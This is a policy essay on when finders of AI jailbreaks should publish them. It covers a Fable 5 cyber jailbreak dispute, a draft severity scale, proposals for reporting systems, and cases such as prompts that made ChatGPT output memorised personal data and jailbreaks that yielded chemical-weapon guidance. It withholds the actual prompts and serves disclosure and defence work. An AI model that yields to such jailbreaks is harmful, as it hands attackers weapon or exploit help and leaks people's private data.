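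The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had a strong interest in a low severity rating, although its comparison with other models is specific evidence for its assessment. The government's decision doesn't settle the dispute, because officials may have accepted that assessment or may only have been satisfied with the fix.

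Anthropic then opened a new channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as much more open than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than weapons-related ones because of outside pressure, and the timing fits that explanation. Even this program sets no date after which finders can publish without Anthropic's agreement.

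### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The Fable 5 dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Software has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for years. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a counterpart for cyber jailbreaks, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

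| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Attackers need less effort and skill to turn the technique into an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors cannot lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with others.

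Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have rated as serious, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. The same result today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, the Amazon jailbreak as Anthropic describes it would also rate at or near CJS-0. Anthropic therefore helped write a standard that favours its own side of the dispute. But the principle is reasonable, and CNAS independently proposed giving less weight to capabilities that are already available.

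A jailbreak's discoverability score is zero if the technique takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak can therefore raise its severity. A jailbreak can also become less severe while its finder waits to publish, as other models gain the same abilities. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but the draft doesn't set a repair deadline for each severity level.

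### Proposals for a shared system

People who find flaws need to know where to report them, which a severity scale doesn't cover, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors addressed both problems in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, finders would fill in a standard report that names the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and identifies the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, the report should also include statistics on how often they occur, to answer the objection that any model makes occasional mistakes.

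The paper's second recommendation was a legal safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow published testing rules. Developers' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so researchers who test a model may be violating those terms. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that researchers should also be protected from punitive account bans. Anthropic already promises not to sue good-faith researchers under its security bounty, though it alone decides who has acted in good faith.

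The most ambitious recommendation was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including developers, companies that build on their models and government agencies. In April 2025, Stanford HAI reported that the team was discussing a pilot with partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for such an institution in August 2026.

Members of the same group have since built the reporting form as part of FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while designing it. A finder answers at least six questions, and the system produces a report that developers' software can read. The finder can download the report or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and incident databases. One recipient is CERT's coordination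 center (CERT/CC), which has decades of experience handling software flaws that affect several vendors.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a working demo of FLARE-AI, their system for reporting AI flaws, on 1 July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). At that stage it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Sending reports widely also increases the risk of leaks, which makes Project Zero reluctant to share its own. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting the finder choose who receives them, but it can't stop a recipient from leaking one. If a jailbreak affects several companies, though, limiting who gets the report would leave some of them unaware of the flaw.

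Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed four measures that developers could adopt immediately:

- Non-disclosure agreements would cover only full prompts and harmful outputs, and would let finders inform governments and other affected developers.
- Developers would publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programs would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
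- Developers would regularly share data on jailbreaks and defences.

Part of what the last measure requires already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check finders' identities, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government agencies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release figures on how long developers took to fix each model's flaws. Those figures would put some public pressure on slow developers without revealing any jailbreak.

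CNAS proposes giving the US government the central role. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on other companies' models. They would judge severity by four measures: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and extended autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain the technique. Anthropic accepted part of this approach after the Fable 5 dispute, when it promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.

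### Who would decide when to publish?

None of these proposals sets a fixed number of days, and they give control over publication to different people.

| Proposal | Time before publication | Who may extend it | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | No period given | No rule given | The finder can appeal a rejection, but there is no rule for silence |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | The center chooses a period for sensitive flaws | The center helps resolve requests for more time | The public learns of the flaw after the period |
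| FLARE-AI | The finder states a planned period | The finder | The finder decides what to do next |
| Independent clearinghouse | A "limited embargo" with reasonable time for a fix | No rule given | The finder can publish a general account after the embargo |
| Government intake | No period given | The government authorises publication | The government can order measures up to ending public access |

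Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan is the closest to Project Zero's rule, because a finder could publish after the agreed period even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. But the finder would reveal much less than Project Zero does, because full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential.

The Disclosure Coordination Center would also eventually inform the public, but a developer could keep asking it for more time. Cattell and colleagues didn't include a deadline in their own process, although they cited Google researchers who gave OpenAI 90 days' private notice of a flaw in ChatGPT before publishing it.

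Sending reports to the government would put the most pressure on a developer that ignores them, since officials could restrict its model. But the finder would need the government's permission to publish, and CNAS sets no deadline for officials to decide.

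## Would a fixed deadline work for a flaw in an AI model?

Researchers have already applied the 90-day norm to an AI model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an unusual kind of prompt could make ChatGPT drop its conversational style and output memorised training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers recovered over ten thousand examples for about $200. They noticed the behaviour on 11 July 2023, recognised the text as training data on 31 July, and told OpenAI on 30 August. They published on 28 November, 90 days later.

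OpenAI worked with the researchers on a mitigation, and when 404 Media tried to repeat the attack, ChatGPT refused the request. But OpenAI had blocked only the known attack. In a companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers warned that the model still contained the memorised text and that different prompts might bring it out. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) described two attacks on ChatGPT and similar products, up from one in the 2023 version of the study. The additional attack fits the warning, though the study wasn't a test of OpenAI's patch.

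It was also an easy case. The attack did not work on any other company's product the researchers tested, OpenAI cooperated, and the known attack had stopped working by the time the researchers published. The case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had ignored them.

Project Zero's reasoning implies that its deadline depends on five conditions, though it doesn't list them: someone can fix the flaw, someone can check the fix, other people may soon find the same flaw, the finder is free to publish, and the vendor believes the finder will publish.

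### Can developers fix a jailbreak?

Google says that jailbreaks need long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block whole classes of them quickly.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on six known jailbreak strategies in *Rapid Response*. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations per strategy, and used these to train a classifier that screens requests. Attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using unseen variants succeeded 93.6% less often. The defended model refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

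That still leaves about one in sixteen of the previously successful variants working. If each had an independent 6.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 48% chance of getting at least one through. Real variants aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. The 6.4% also comes from a test set built for the benchmark, and an attacker who can experiment against the new classifier might do better.

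Variants survive because of how models learn to refuse. As CNAS explains, a model learns from examples the boundary between requests it should answer and those it should refuse. More examples make the boundary more accurate, but never accurate everywhere. A software patch can often remove the faulty code, but a new classifier corrects the boundary mainly around the examples its developer has seen.

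Researchers also keep finding new attacks. CNAS reports that in January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing Anthropic's defences. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a stronger attack method. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

A deadline for making a model resistant to all jailbreaks would therefore be pointless, but a deadline for blocking a reported technique and its close variants looks feasible. Anthropic took 18 days from the US government's directive to announce a classifier against the technique Amazon had reported, which is fast enough even for a 30-day deadline. However, Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only that technique, and it gave none for variants.

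### Can anyone check the fix?

Someone who reports a software flaw can check the fix by rerunning the original demonstration and often by inspecting the patch. Someone who reports a flaw in a hosted model usually sees only the model's answers, which can vary between attempts, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed. A useful check would measure how often the attack succeeds over many attempts, including variants the developer has not seen from the reporter. It would also count refusals of harmless requests, since a developer could stop a jailbreak by making the model refuse almost everything.

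A rule like Full X, under which publication doesn't depend on a fix, would spare AI researchers many arguments over partial fixes, but only for flaws that are safe to publish even if the fix has failed.

### Will someone else find the flaw soon?

In the 2023 case, Nasr and colleagues noted that several independent researchers came across the trick in early August, before OpenAI had received the report, but didn't realise that the output was training data.

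Jailbreaks may be easier still to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. None of this measures how often flaws are rediscovered, but it suggests that many attackers could each find a different jailbreak.

If attackers have many jailbreaks to choose from, fixing one protects the public less and publishing one helps attackers less, so the cases for urgency and secrecy are both weaker. A technique that takes a specialist months to find is different, because others are unlikely to find it soon and publishing it could do much more harm.

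### Hosted models and released weights

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, so one change can protect every user at once. OpenAI reported that it fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, within one business day of hearing about them from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This shows how quickly a hosted fix can reach users, but not that developers can fix jailbreaks as quickly, because the attack combined conventional software vulnerabilities with the hijacking of an AI agent.

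Because there is almost no patch gap, there is little reason to wait another 30 days after the fix, as Project Zero did under 90+30. The developer can also disable a feature or withdraw the model while it works on a fix, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Both points support a window well under 90 days.

Some developers instead release a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. They can publish a safer version later but have no practical way to recall copies people already have. Anyone with a copy can also run it without a separate safety classifier. The patch gap could therefore last as long as anyone uses the old version.

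For released weights, a deadline would mainly warn people. Companies that host the model could use the embargo to add their own filters, and the developer could correct the next version. But if publishing a jailbreak would be dangerous on day one, it may be just as dangerous on day 90, because the old copies will still be vulnerable.

### Flaws that several developers share

When several companies' models share a jailbreak, their developers need a joint embargo. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on as many as eight services. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. That gave the first five 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17.

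CERT/CC reported that affected companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It published a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". Outsiders therefore had little evidence of which companies had fixed what.

Spectre and Meltdown are the nearest precedent for a longer joint embargo. SecurityWeek reported that Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the affected companies, and allowed more than its usual 90 days because the flaws and their remedies were complex. The story then leaked, forcing the companies to publish early, on 3 January 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

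US senators objected to how vendors chose whom to tell about Meltdown and Spectre before publication. Intel had reportedly alerted customers, including Chinese companies, before it notified the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, Senator John Thune said that only IBM reported contacting the government before publication, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate.

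AI developers could probably use a much shorter joint embargo, since each can change its own hosted model without waiting for new hardware. But the finder or a coordinator would need to decide beforehand which companies and governments to include, and notify all the developers on the same day.

### Is the threat to publish credible?

Many people who find flaws aren't free to publish them, because the bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require non-disclosure agreements. Permission to publish ordinary security flaws can also be slow. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), one researcher's account, describes reporting a leak of data between ChatGPT users. OpenAI accepted the report, fixed the flaw and paid $2,000, but had not approved publication because its analysis was still under way. Under Project Zero's rule, Uzonyi would not have needed OpenAI's approval.

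Being free to publish is not enough if the finder thinks publishing is too dangerous. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

A 90-day deadline would have run out by the end of January 2026. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer blocks it, and a developer that knows this has little reason to fear the deadline.

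Project Zero's "WontFix" rule has the same problem. Taken literally, it would let a finder publish any jailbreak that a developer declares out of scope, even one that helps people build weapons.

A developer can exclude jailbreaks from its bounty and still intend to fix them, so the exclusion shouldn't be treated as a refusal. SpaceXAI's bounty, for example, excludes model problems but tells finders to email its safety team. Even if a developer did refuse to fix a jailbreak, a dangerous method still wouldn't be safe to publish.

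The literal rule works well for harmless behaviour. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them. A finder has no reason to keep such a technique secret. For a dangerous jailbreak, if the developer declines to act on a report, the finder could instead be free to publish that refusal and a general description of the harm, but not the method. The developer would still face consequences for dismissing a report carelessly.

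### What could a finder publish instead?

The date can be fixed even if the finder doesn't publish everything that day. The least revealing option is a notice that a report exists, like the ones Project Zero posts soon after contacting a vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave did something similar in August 2026 when they described SpaceXAI's silence without giving the jailbreak. Since all models have jailbreaks, attackers learn little from such a notice, and it gives customers a reason to question the developer. But readers have to trust the finder's judgement that the flaw is serious.

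If the finder tells a government, officials may act before anyone has established how serious the flaw is. After the government restricted Fable 5, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security expert Katie Moussouris had seen Amazon's findings. She said they involved prompts for defensive security work, not mass exploitation of the model. Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline by then.

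Notifying other developers carries less of that risk and may protect their users directly, though it makes a leak more likely. The terms of Anthropic's general security program already allow researchers to report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services.

A redacted account would tell the public more. In its 2025 note, CERT/CC explained the general idea behind each jailbreak without printing the complete prompts. A skilled reader might still reconstruct the prompts, but that risk was tolerable for jailbreaks that CERT/CC considered low severity on their own. For a weapons-related jailbreak, a safe account might have to omit the technique and give only the model, the kind of harm, the dates and the developer's response.

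Publishing how long each developer takes to fix its flaws would not disclose how to exploit them. But readers would have to trust whoever decided that a flaw was fixed, and developers could improve their figures with patches that block only the reported prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that regulators could eventually base mandatory repair times on such figures. That would give the deadline legal force and make it less dependent on publicity.

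### The case for a deadline and the case against

The strongest argument for a deadline is that developers currently decide whether to answer a report, how serious the flaw is and when to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits encourages silence, because a record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. A deadline that the developer cannot move would limit the delay. The developer of a hosted model also needs less time to deliver a fix than most software vendors do.

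A deadline may put little pressure on a developer if the finder will publish only a notice. This is a serious weakness, and there is no evidence that a notice alone would have made xAI act. But a dated public notice would make it harder for a developer to claim later that it hadn't known about the flaw, and other developers could start checking their own models.

The best argument against a deadline is that publishing a jailbreak can help attackers far more than publishing a software flaw. Project Zero's defence that attackers need to do further work to use its reports doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, which someone may be able to use just by copying a piece of text. If the jailbreak provides real help with a weapon, even one additional user could matter, and a developer missing the deadline would not justify that risk.

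This is a strong objection to publishing a working method, but not to setting a deadline for a safer form of disclosure. It is also a weak objection to publishing flaws such as biased output, or jailbreaks that produce only what a search engine would find. A finder could publish those in full on the deadline, as Project Zero does.

A deadline might also encourage developers to block only the exact prompt in the report, leaving its variants working. Willis saw vendors make similarly narrow fixes to software, and filtering out a single prompt takes even less work. The finder could discourage this by testing the undisclosed variants on the deadline day and publishing only the share that still worked.
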